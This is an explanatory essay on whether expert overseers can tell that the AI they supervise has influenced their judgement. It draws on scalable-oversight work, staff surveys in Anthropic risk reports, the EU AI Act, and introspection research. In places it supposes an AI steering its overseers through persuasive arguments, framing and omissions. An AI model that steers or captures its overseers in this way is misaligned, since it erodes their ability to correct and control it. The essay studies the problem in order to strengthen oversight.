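# Can expert overseers tell whether the AI they supervise has influenced them?

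## What does it mean for an overseer to be influenced, and who relies on the overseer's word?

Human oversight of AI means having people judge what an AI system produces or does, so that they can approve it, correct it or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a paper that tries to standardize the field's terms, defines it as deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. An overseer is a person whose judgement others rely on when they approve, correct, train or restrict such a system. Some overseers are developers who watch technical measurements. Others are specialists (doctors, lawyers, scientists) who check the output against what they know. All such oversight assumes that the overseer's judgement stays at least partly independent of the system, and often the only evidence for that is the overseer's own word.

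Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes a senior neuroscientist who asks AI for feedback on her grant proposals. She told him she isn't worried that it affects her thinking, because her "mind is active" and she doesn't feel "beholden to the comments". Her position is much like an overseer's, since she reads what the system wrote, decides what to accept, and is responsible for the result. Requarth sees some merit in her reasoning, because a neuroscientist can presumably tell when a suggestion gets the science wrong. But he worries that spotting a wrong suggestion is a different mental operation from noticing that one's whole sense of the problem has shifted. He admits that he relies on the same test when he uses AI on a difficult email or an outline. He asks himself whether it feels as if the AI is influencing him, and he keeps no record that could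 show the feeling is wrong.

This is one anecdote, and nobody compared the neuroscientist's proposals with and without the feedback. She may be right about herself. Requarth most wants to see a study that follows scientists using AI in their own field and looks for shifts they had not noticed, but he says none exists yet. He allows that science may attract people who resist influence better than most, but he still puts the burden of proof on any group that claims to be the exception. Whether the burden belongs there depends on experiments with other people doing other tasks.

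The stakes rise as AI systems improve. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, to paraphrase Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "amplified oversight" instead, because "scalable" can also mean covering a very large number of outputs. The usual approach to this problem is to give the overseer help from AI. For example, one model might criticise another's answer, or two copies of a model might argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, a method known as debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the general set-up as a weaker but trusted judge, either a person or another model, trying to evaluate a stronger, untrusted model and get useful work out of it.

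Keeping overseers away from AI can't protect their independence in scalable oversight, because the method requires them to read fluent, AI-written arguments about things the AI may understand better than they do. *Confirmation bias* also warns that evaluators are probably more likely to defer inappropriately when they believe the system knows more than they do, and in scalable oversight that belief will often be correct.

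### Influence as a difference between two verdicts

In ordinary speech "influence" can mean almost anything from being informed to being manipulated. A narrower definition comes from the statistics of cause and effect. Take one overseer and one case. Let Y(1) be the verdict she gives after exposure to the system, and let Y(0) be the verdict the same overseer would have given on the same case without that exposure. Then:

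influence = Y(1) − Y(0)

Suppose an overseer reads an analysis that a model drafted and scores the risk of releasing that model at 4 out of 10. If she would have scored it at 6 without the analysis, the influence is 4 − 6 = −2. For a yes-or-no verdict, with approval counted as 1 and rejection as 0, the influence is 1 if the analysis turned a rejection into an approval, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it didn't change the verdict.

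Nobody ever observes both numbers. Once the overseer has read the analysis, no log or transcript contains Y(0), the verdict she would have reached without it. She remembers reading the analysis and knows what she concluded, but she too can only imagine what she would have concluded otherwise. Writing down her opinion beforehand helps, though even that opinion isn't quite Y(0), because a second look at the case might have changed her mind with no AI involved. Researchers can estimate the average influence across many overseers by randomly choosing which ones read the analysis, but the average doesn't show how much any one of them was influenced.

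This is why an overseer's self-report, her own statement about whether, how much or in which direction the system influenced her, is best thought of as an estimate. It may be a good one, because she knows things about her own reasoning that an outsider doesn't. But she can also deny a shift of −2 that took place or report a shift that never happened.

The definition of influence compares the overseer's conclusion with and without the AI's analysis, holding everything else fixed, so Y(0), the conclusion without it, need not be correct or free of other influences. In the discussion under a blog post by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, the Google DeepMind researchers behind the work on amplified oversight, a reader pointed out that human conclusions change with fairly arbitrary things, such as what people happen to have read and how someone framed an argument to them. The researchers agreed that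 introspection and preference judgements can be unreliable, and suggested deliberation and incentives for careful thought as partial remedies. The reader seems right, which would mean that an overseer who never saw the AI's analysis was still influenced by something else, perhaps a colleague or last week's news.

The objection does show that "without exposure" needs to be defined. It could mean without this morning's analysis or without the past year of daily work alongside the system, and these can give very different answers. Imagine that over the year our overseer has come to regard a certain kind of shortcut in the model's work as normal. This morning she writes down her verdict before opening the analysis, reads the analysis, and changes nothing. The analysis had no influence on her verdict, but the year of work may have had a large influence, which was already present in the verdict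 she wrote down first.

Overseer capture is a lasting influence of this sort that moves a person's verdicts in the system's favour, or towards the system's views, whether or not the system is right. It does not require bribery or bad faith, so a captured overseer can be sincere when she says that nothing has changed.

### Learning, following, and asking different questions

An overseer can be right to let the model influence her. If its analysis contained a good argument that the risk really is 4, a competent overseer ought to move from 6 to 4. In an experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on two question-answering tests than the assistant did alone, and better than they did unaided. To improve, they must have changed some of their answers because of the assistant. An overseer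 whom nothing the system wrote could ever move would be useless for scalable oversight, which is meant for cases where she needs the system's help.

Influence becomes a concern when the overseer would have changed her verdict whether or not the argument was sound. Suppose there are two versions of the analysis that argues for a risk of 4, one sound and one with a flaw she is able to find. An overseer who learns from arguments moves to 4 after the sound version and stays near 6 after the flawed one, while an overseer who follows the system moves to 4 both times. If they see only the sound version, they are indistinguishable, because they reach the same verdict and each may sincerely feel that the argument persuaded her. The difference shows up only across a run of cases that includes some where the system is wrong, and an overseer doing real work seldom knows which cases those are.

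Following a system can be sensible. In the fact-checking task that Jain and colleagues used, the AI rater judged 87.7% of sentences correctly and unaided people averaged 75.1%, so a person who simply copied the AI would usually have raised her score. But she would have caught none of its mistakes. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same point about raters who receive the answer along with a persuasive explanation. They might always defer, which could remove the benefit of having a human involved. That may be acceptable to an organisation that only wants accurate labels, but not to one that wants someone to catch the system's errors.

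An overseer can be wrong without deferring to anyone. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) addresses the problem that evaluators may form false beliefs about what an AI did in a complicated task and then give unreliable feedback. Whether an evaluator's mistake counts as influence depends on where the false belief came from. She may have misread a log on her own, or she may have trusted the system's summary of it. Lang and Forré propose modeling evaluators' beliefs so that whoever trains the system can interpret the feedback in light of what the evaluator probably thought the AI did.

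Some influence may not show up in an overseer's verdicts at all. Requarth argues that when AI feedback flags a problem in a draft, that problem becomes prominent in the writer's mind whether or not she likes the proposed fix. She can reject every suggestion and still end up thinking about different questions from the ones she started with. In oversight, a reviewer might rate the five risks on a model's list exactly as she would have unaided, so that Y(1) − Y(0) is zero for each, but because of the list fail to raise a sixth risk that she would have raised if she had started with a blank page.

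I would not expect her to notice, and neither would Requarth.

An overseer can remember and count the AI's suggestions that she rejected, but not the questions that never occurred to her. Rejecting a dozen suggestions gives her real evidence of independence on those dozen, but it may also mislead her into thinking she was independent on everything else.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) gives a more general account of how this happens. A system's authority often begins before anyone makes a decision, when it helps define what the decision is about, so that need becomes a predicted cost and merit becomes a score. A person can keep formal responsibility for the decision while the system redirects her attention and confidence. Ji is mainly concerned with the people subject to such decisions, and the argument is philosophical, so it doesn't estimate how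 often overseers lose track of a question in this way. The new question can be a better one, in which case the overseer has learned something. But adopting whatever framing the system supplies, good or bad, threatens her independence.

### Where institutions take the overseer's word

European law already relies on overseers' self-awareness. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, and paragraph 4(b) deals with automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output with too little checking. The European Commission's *Article 14*, as consolidated in July 2026, requires that a high-risk system be supplied to users in a form that enables overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the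 system.

The duty concerns only what the design enables, "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article doesn't require anyone to measure whether overseers over-rely on the system. An overseer can know that automation bias exists without knowing whether it affected her judgment in a particular case. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce, and that the Act, by focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, does too little about design and context as causes of the bias.

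For remote biometric identification, which picks people out by their faces or other bodily features, paragraph 5 of the same article requires at least two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Adding a second verifier provides a check that doesn't depend on whether the first can tell that the system has influenced them, but the check is weaker if both have seen the same output.

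None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, applies Article 14 from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

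AI laboratories rely on their staff's judgement more directly. One risk they assess is that a model could automate AI research and so speed up the development of further models. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model to be informative, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, an evaluation group, examined the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a respondent who thought it impossible would give the same answer as one who put the chance at 45%.

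The survey was also introduced as a main input to ruling the capability out, and a table heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 participants still gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic went back to those five to clarify and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think they put strong pressure on anyone. Based on its own trials with software developers, it also doubted that people are well calibrated about AI's effects on their work. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but it relied on evidence from outside the survey, such as its own tests and the months of public use since the model's release.

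Anthropic surveyed staff again for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Of 18 participants, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so with three months of work on its tooling. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations with respondents would lower these numbers, as they had the previous time, but did not hold them. It based its verdict mainly on staff's extensive daily use of the model. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its risk policy, made the final qualitative judgement, drawing on conversations with employees and observation of their work.

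Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, says that daily use remained "the most significant factor" in judging whether the model could replace researchers. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks.) Anthropic also had other evidence, including a test in which models had to diagnose engineering problems whose causes its staff had already found. Mythos 5.1 scored below the 85% that Anthropic would expect of a model able to replace those staff. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again judged the model "far from substituting" for research staff.

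Outside evaluators also rely partly on the overseers' word. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on a strong result in a contest to train a small language model quickly, along with Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR directs readers to its later assessment, which drew on much more internal information.

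These documents aren't evidence of capture. The surveys were about what the model could do, and most of METR's complaints would apply to a badly worded survey about any tool. But the surveys relied on the judgment of employees who had been working with the model. If a model handles the easily checked parts of research well, its users might come to think of research as mostly those parts and overrate the model. Or a few memorable failures might lead them to underrate it. Asking the same people for their impression of the model can't reveal either shift.

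This kind of reliance depends on three claims. The first is that overseers can see influence, meaning that a person's own estimate of Y(1) − Y(0) roughly tracks the real difference. The second is that experts see it better than other people do. The neuroscientist's confidence depends on this second claim, which is easy to confuse with the claim that experts resist influence better. Someone who knows a field well might reject more bad suggestions and still be no better at noticing the ones they accepted. The third is that asking overseers is enough, so an institution can accept their answer without measuring anything itself. This could be false even if overseers see influence perfectly well, since a person who has noticed it may have reasons not to say so.

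## Can people report what shaped a judgement?

When an overseer says that a system did not influence her, she is making a claim about what caused her verdict. Psychologists have argued for almost fifty years about how much people know about such causes. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) claimed that people who explain their own judgements are usually reporting a theory about what tends to cause judgements of that kind, rather than something they observed. Later researchers have mostly defended or attacked this pessimistic view.

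Suppose a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people enjoy parties, came up with the obvious answer, and checked that his worst enemies hadn't been there. His explanation may well be right, but a stranger could have given the same one.

On this view, people accurately report what shaped a judgement when the real cause is easy to notice and seems plausible. Otherwise, they miss it and name a more plausible cause.

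### Stockings, a power saw and a job application

In the most famous demonstration, Nisbett and Wilson pretended to run a consumer survey in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewer asked why, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone said no.

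The study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It came out of a failed attempt to sway shoppers with the smell of the clothes, and Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. They also conceded that the factor they varied in their experiments was often only one of several causes, so a participant who named a different cause might have been right about the more important one.

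People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. In one experiment, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, yet 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating, apparently because noise is a plausible reason for disliking a film. In another, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving a description of the baby's messy crib out of some copies made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. So an overseer who admits to being influenced isn't automatically more reliable than one who denies it.

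Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran a more direct test of the theory. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. Five details varied from file to file: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and then said how each detail had affected each judgement. A separate group of observers never saw the file and simply guessed how such details would affect a person. Nisbett and Wilson give the resulting correlations, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated:

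| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports against the real effects | Readers' reports against observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers seemed to know what had shaped their view of her intelligence, but to have no idea what had shaped their other judgements of her. Observers did just as well on intelligence. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the real effects, because everybody knows that good grades make a person look clever. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter standard: an accurate report counts as awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who has a general description of the situation.

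It's a good standard, and later researchers adopted it. But the correlations are weak evidence, because each is based on only five details. They also compare group averages, so they can't show whether any particular reader knew what had influenced her.

### Causes and processes

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the theory never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the experiments used unsuitable statistical tests. They reanalysed the job-application data and found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes. They thought it more productive to ask when people have such access than whether they have it. In 1980, Peter White published what he called a refutation of the theory. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) note in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that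 critics have faulted much of the research for its methods, citing both replies and a 2014 critical review by Ben Newell and David Shanks.

One such fault, pressed by Newell and Shanks, is that the interviewer asked about position but not about the comparisons shoppers made. Position may have affected their choices only through those comparisons. A shopper who works along the table from left to right, and prefers each new pair so long as it seems no worse than the last, will end up with the pair on the right. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested something like this, a habit of "shopping around" before settling on anything. If that is how she chose, she can truthfully say that she compared the stockings for quality and never considered their position.

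*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) offered a general account of when reports fail. People can report information that they attended to at the time, because it passed through short-term memory. If they are asked about something they never attended to, they have nothing to remember, so they infer an answer. This account explains the same errors as the theory of plausible causes, but it allows reports to be accurate much more often.

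It also suggests how to tell a memory from an inference. If someone merely agrees that she broke a problem into smaller goals, Ericsson and Simon would learn little, because she could agree without remembering anything. But if she immediately names particular goals that fit the other evidence about how she solved the problem, she probably remembers them. By the same reasoning, "I kept an open mind about the AI's comments" is poor evidence of what an overseer did, and "I rejected its second argument because the sample was too small" is better evidence.

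*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy paper, goes further in defence of introspection, arguing that sceptics have mistaken the psychological causes of a mental process for the process itself, and reasoning and retrospection for introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) likewise describes introspection as a way of learning about current or very recent mental states. A shopper may accurately observe that she is comparing the weave of two pairs of stockings, but she will not learn from this why she keeps choosing the pair on the right.

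This seems correct. If people can introspect on their process of judging but not on what caused it to go the way it did, then they can't detect influence by introspection. The shopper saw the stockings in only one arrangement, and she couldn't learn what she would have picked from a different one by examining her own thoughts. An overseer has the same problem with Y(0), her verdict without the AI's analysis.

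### What people do know about their choices

Even so, people may know a good deal about how they judge. Morris and colleagues provide the best evidence that they do, from five studies with 1,144 participants. The participants who made choices each made 100, between two homes to rent or between two real films. A table described each option on nine attributes, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Those who chose between films had to watch the trailer for one of their picks, so that their choices had a small consequence. Afterwards, the participants who had made choices reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts.

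To check these reports, the researchers needed to find out what the weights really were. In the textbook model of such a choice, a person gives each option a value V by adding up its scores on the nine attributes, a₁ to a₉, after multiplying each by the weight w that she puts on it:

V = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

In the textbook model, the larger the gap between the values of two homes, the more likely a participant is to choose the better one. After 100 choices, a computer can estimate the attribute weights that best explain what she picked. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of people who simplify, for instance by considering only one attribute. Only 40% of participants fitted the textbook model. Earlier research had assumed that everyone did, which probably made people seem less aware of how they chose than they were.

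For each person, the researchers then correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 in the study of films. Around half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, and they could get a perfect score by naming it. Excluding these people lowered the averages only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were worse at describing their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which of the three shortcuts they had used, while random guessing would have given about 17%.

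Those figures could still come from plausible theories, so Morris and colleagues applied the outsider test. They showed new participants every choice that one earlier participant had made and paid them a bonus for describing that person's weights accurately. This was a much tougher test than the one in the job-application study, where observers had only a summary. The people who had made the choices still did better, even without a bonus for accuracy. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films.

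The choosers might have drawn on private information other than introspection, such as memories of past house-hunting. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the gap, because people with more experience of such choices weren't more accurate. They don't claim to have ruled it out.

The results surprised decision scientists. The researchers asked 147 of them to predict the average correlation for homes, and the mean prediction was 0.44. Three predicted 0.80 and nobody predicted more. Anyone who dismisses an overseer's account of her own reasoning because they think psychology has discredited introspection is relying on an outdated view of the research.

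Institutions often have little evidence besides how sure an overseer sounds, but the article reports no test of whether more confident participants were more accurate. Other research it cites has found that people's confidence in a choice often tracks how good the choice was, but confidence in one's explanation of the choice is different. The nearest evidence comes from questionnaires in which participants rated their own self-reflection and insight. Neither these ratings nor a measure of reasoning ability predicted accuracy. Individuals ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and Morris and colleagues could not explain most of the variation.

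*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, a set of experiments with 2,191 participants, found that people's reports of how much they wanted various outcomes closely matched the preferences revealed by their choices, and were more accurate than observers' inferences. When the experimenters shifted people's social preferences, the reports shifted too. But people whose motives fell short of their own standards tended to give distorted reports of how much they cared about others. An overseer who prides herself on her independence may have a similar reason to misjudge how independent she is.

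### Knowing a preference without knowing that it changed

These experiments all asked people what mattered to them in choices they had just made, not to report an outside influence. People could answer accurately while knowing nothing about how those things came to matter to them.

Suppose an overseer gives a weight of 0.6 to the severity of a model's failures and 0.4 to their frequency. After she reads an AI's analysis, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. If someone asks what she cares about, she correctly says "mostly frequency". But she may sincerely and wrongly deny that the analysis influenced her, because her current weighting seems sensible to her. Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment to test whether people can report such changes. Researchers would alter how participants choose in a way the participants couldn't easily predict, perhaps with subtle visual cues, and then ask them how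 their choosing had changed.

To notice that her opinion has changed, a person has to remember what it was, and the evidence on this is discouraging. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1970 experiment by Daryl Bem and H. Keith McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own views. Those who felt they had chosen freely to write moved towards the position they had argued for. When Bem and McConnell asked what they had thought a week earlier, those whose opinions had moved said they had held the same opinion then, while a control group remembered its earlier opinions without difficulty.

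In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman surveyed high school students on 30 social issues, including busing, which meant transporting children between districts to racially integrate schools. A week or two later, they put the students into groups of three who all agreed about busing, and added a fourth student who was secretly working for them and had persuasive arguments for the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up against it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answers and warned that they would check. On average, the original supporters recalled having opposed busing, and recalled opposing it more strongly than the original opponents did. Some students said the discussion had made them more aware of the issue, but nobody said it had changed their mind.

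Both experiments are more than fifty years old, and students arguing about school buses are in a very different situation from a safety reviewer reading test results. But ordinary forgetting can't explain the results, because people in the control groups, who hadn't been persuaded, remembered their opinions well. The people who remembered poorly were those whose opinions had changed, and theirs are the self-reports an institution would most need.

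This also resolves an apparent conflict with the experiments on motives. People's reports of their current preferences can stay accurate as those preferences change, but people don't notice the change because they rely on their current preference when they try to remember the old one.

### Giving reasons for someone else's answer

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues studied this kind of error under tighter control. They asked people which of two faces was more attractive, then sometimes showed them the rejected face as if they had chosen it. Many people didn't notice the switch and went on to explain why they preferred that face. Researchers have since found this effect, known as choice blindness, in taste tests at a supermarket, in financial decisions and in eyewitness testimony. The explanations can't be memories of why these people chose the option, because they had chosen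 the other one. Yet the explanations closely resemble the ones people give for their real choices.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether people notice changes to their own stated political opinions, which they might be expected to know. In the first of two experiments, 140 people in Sweden used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant then went over four of the answers with an experimenter. The tablet had secretly moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Participants could correct any answer that looked wrong, but they left 52% of the altered answers uncorrected. In the second experiment, with 232 people, they left 50% uncorrected.

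Half of the participants only had to confirm their answers, while the other half also had to explain them. Everyone rated the same statements again a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. Where people had accepted an altered answer, their opinions moved towards it. Across both experiments, these opinions moved about 17 points further than opinions on statements where people had caught the alteration. Giving reasons added about another 10 points. The shift shrank over the following week but did not disappear. In the first experiment, people's ratings a week later were on the opposite side from their original opinion for 41% of the altered answers they had accepted, compared with 12% of the answers that the tablet had not altered. In the second, the figures were 47% and 17%.

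The extra 10 points need some caution. Strandberg and colleagues randomly assigned who would give reasons, but participants chose which answers to correct, and those who had to give reasons corrected somewhat more of the altered answers (53% against 44% in the first experiment). The ones they left uncorrected may have been those they cared about least, and so the easiest to shift. When the researchers compared all the altered answers, corrected or not, giving reasons made no statistically clear difference. In that stricter comparison, altering an answer still had an effect of 12 or 13 points at first, and after a week about 5 points in one experiment and 7 in the other.

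People were more likely to catch an alteration when they had been sure of their original answer, but in the first experiment their initial confidence didn't predict how far their opinion moved afterwards. In the second experiment, politically engaged people were no more likely than others to catch an alteration.

AI systems don't usually falsify a reviewer's answers, but an assistant that drafts her rationale or summarises what she said last month can get her position slightly wrong, and she may then defend the position she reads. Organisations often ask reviewers to justify their decisions in writing, partly as a safeguard. The written reasons may look excellent but reveal little about what led to the verdict, and writing them might even make the reviewer more committed to it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) similarly worried that when people are asked why they feel as they do, they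 give reasons that are plausible and come to mind easily but aren't always accurate, and that thinking about these reasons can be disruptive.

### When could an overseer report an AI's influence?

Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports when the real cause comes readily to mind, seems plausible, and has few plausible rivals. Ericsson and Simon require that the person attended to the cause at the time. Delay makes accurate reporting harder, since people forget what was in front of them and fill the gap with theories. An overseer who wants to report a change in her view also needs a reliable record of her earlier view.

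Some AI influence could meet all of these conditions. Suppose an overseer scores models on a form with nine fixed criteria, and a system writes a paragraph urging her to care more about one of them. She recognises the paragraph as an argument and knows that arguments change minds. If she wrote down her weights beforehand, she can probably say how the paragraph changed them. Her task looks a lot like choosing between homes in a table, with listed attributes and preferences stable enough to measure. She is still at a disadvantage, because Morris and colleagues told their participants at the outset to pay attention to how they were choosing, while an overseer with forty cases to get through may be attending only to the cases.

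Her accuracy might also come more from the form than from introspection. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can describe to some extent how they weight different factors, which Nisbett and Wilson attribute to their having been taught what the weights should be. They proposed asking such experts for their weights before showing them any cases. If these weights predict the experts' decisions as well as the weights they report afterwards, the later report adds no evidence of self-observation.

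The effects of framing and order of presentation may be especially hard to report. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be particularly blind to what they call the mechanics of judgement: order, position, contrast with whatever came just before, and many forms of anchoring, the pull of a number or opinion seen first. These influences are hard to report because it seems outrageous that they should matter. In one unpublished experiment, students learned how one person had behaved in a study and then estimated the average behaviour of all the participants. They said they had relied on the example to a moderate degree, whether it had strongly affected their estimates or hadn't affected them at all.

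A system that lists a model's risks has to put one first and choose words for each, such as whether to call an event a "failure" or an "edge case". The overseer will think hard about the risks but very little about their order or wording, so under either theory she will have little to report about how the order or wording shaped her judgement.

Omissions are even harder to report, because people seldom name something that didn't happen as a cause of their judgement. An overseer is therefore unlikely to say that an item missing from the system's list shaped her verdict. If the influence built up over a year of daily work, she would also have to remember how she judged such cases a year ago, and the busing experiment suggests that she would base that memory on her present opinion.

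She could also make the opposite mistake. If she lowered her risk score because she reread the test results, she might still attribute the change to the AI's analysis. The analysis is often the most conspicuous thing an overseer reads before deciding, and most people have heard that AI can sway people, so it is an obvious thing to blame, like the power saw in the hall.

Denials of influence have another weakness, even when they come from people who introspect well. Nisbett and Wilson argued that if shoppers had noticed that position was affecting their choices, they would have resisted and the effect would have disappeared. Overseers presumably also resist when they notice a system steering them. If so, any influence that remains in their final verdicts will tend to be influence they didn't notice, and even accurate reports of what they noticed and resisted will be of little help in detecting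 it.

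## Why do people see bias in others and miss it in themselves?

Most people accept that hidden influences distort judgement, but they expect to find them mainly in other people. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot. An overseer with this blind spot might agree that reviewers drift towards an AI system's view, and even name colleagues who have drifted, but make an exception for herself.

### The surveys and their replication

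Pronin, Lin and Ross first demonstrated the effect in *The Bias Blind Spot* in 2002. They gave 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. The students rated, from 1 to 9, how strongly they and the average American showed each one. Their average ratings were 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. Stanford students might simply think they reason better than most Americans, so the researchers asked 30 students in the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap narrowed, with average ratings of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates, and it was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. A more mixed group, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport, also rated themselves less biased than the other travellers there.

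The students did think they were at least as prone as their classmates to procrastinate, fear public speaking and underestimate how long a task would take. Pronin and colleagues argued that people can't help noticing these failings, either at the time or when the deadline passes, but that most biases produce nothing they could notice.

In a further study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that 70 to 80% of people do this, and predicted how they would score on objective measures. Only 19 of the 79 expected a less flattering result. The other 60 said their ratings were accurate or too modest.

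Some of those 60 were right. If half of the 91 students really were better than average, as many as 46 of the 60 could have been right. At least 14 must have been mistaken, but their answers don't show which ones.

A 2021 replication from the University of Hong Kong, with plans published in advance, tested the blind spot on 969 people, most of them Americans recruited online. They too rated themselves less susceptible to bias than others, by a large margin of about one standard deviation (d = −1.00). Unlike the original participants, they also rated themselves less prone to procrastination and other everyday failings, though by much less (d = −0.34). The original researchers had treated the lack of a gap there as support for their theory, but with 30 students they could easily have missed a small one. The results still support a weaker form of the theory, because the gap was larger for biases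 than for failings that people notice.

### Looking inward for something that leaves no trace

Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, traced the blind spot to people's habit of judging their own bias by what they were thinking and other people's by what they did. Suppose an overseer wonders whether an AI's analysis biased her verdict. She searches her thoughts for a wish to agree with it or a memory of giving in. Bias seldom leaves such traces, so she finds none. She may well sincerely remember trying to be fair, and she concludes that she was unbiased. She can't search a colleague's thoughts, so she considers what he did. He approved nearly everything the system recommended, which suggests bias whatever he was thinking. She could judge her own approvals the same way, but she sees no need to because she already knows what she was thinking.

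Pronin (2009), in a chapter of *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology*, calls this overvaluing of one's own thoughts the introspection illusion. In one experiment described in the chapter, students took a bogus test of "social intelligence" and were all told they had done badly. They thought aloud about whether the test was any good, rated its validity, and then judged whether their score had biased that rating. Observers saw each student's score and rating and also judged whether the score had biased the rating.

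The observers suspected more bias in students who were harsher about the test (a correlation of 0.48). The students barely considered their own harshness when judging themselves (a correlation of 0.17), and those who dismissed the test after failing it thought themselves about as unbiased as those who praised it. Half of the observers had also heard the students thinking aloud, but this did not make them any more lenient. They mostly believed that the students' accounts were genuine but didn't consider them conclusive. They were right not to rely on the accounts, since only 3 of the 27 students had voiced any awareness that they might be biased.

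People do sometimes notice their own bias when it comes with a feeling. In another experiment that Pronin describes, students at an elite American university read about a plan to mark down applicants from the north-eastern states. The plan annoyed students from that region, and they took their annoyance as a sign that they might be biased. But they rated themselves as less biased if the experimenter had mentioned that the survey's purple paper irritated people. They had the same stake in the policy, but could now blame their annoyance on the paper. An overseer reading a calm, helpful analysis may have no such feeling to alert her.

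Pronin and Kugler also had students read an article about unconscious influences on behaviour and how little introspection reveals about them. These students did not rate themselves less biased than their classmates, while students who had read an unrelated article did. This supports the mechanism, because people who trusted introspection less had a smaller blind spot. It doesn't show that they were better at detecting a particular bias.

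### Other explanations

The simplest alternative to the introspection account is vanity. Being biased is a fault, and people like to think they have fewer faults than others. Pronin and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations in their airport survey by including some biases that are embarrassing and some that are easy to notice in oneself. They couldn't, because the embarrassing biases were mostly also the ones that are hard to notice. The size of the gap did correlate more strongly with how bad a bias sounded (0.70) than with how hard it was to notice (0.42). The replication's small gap for everyday failings is also consistent with vanity.

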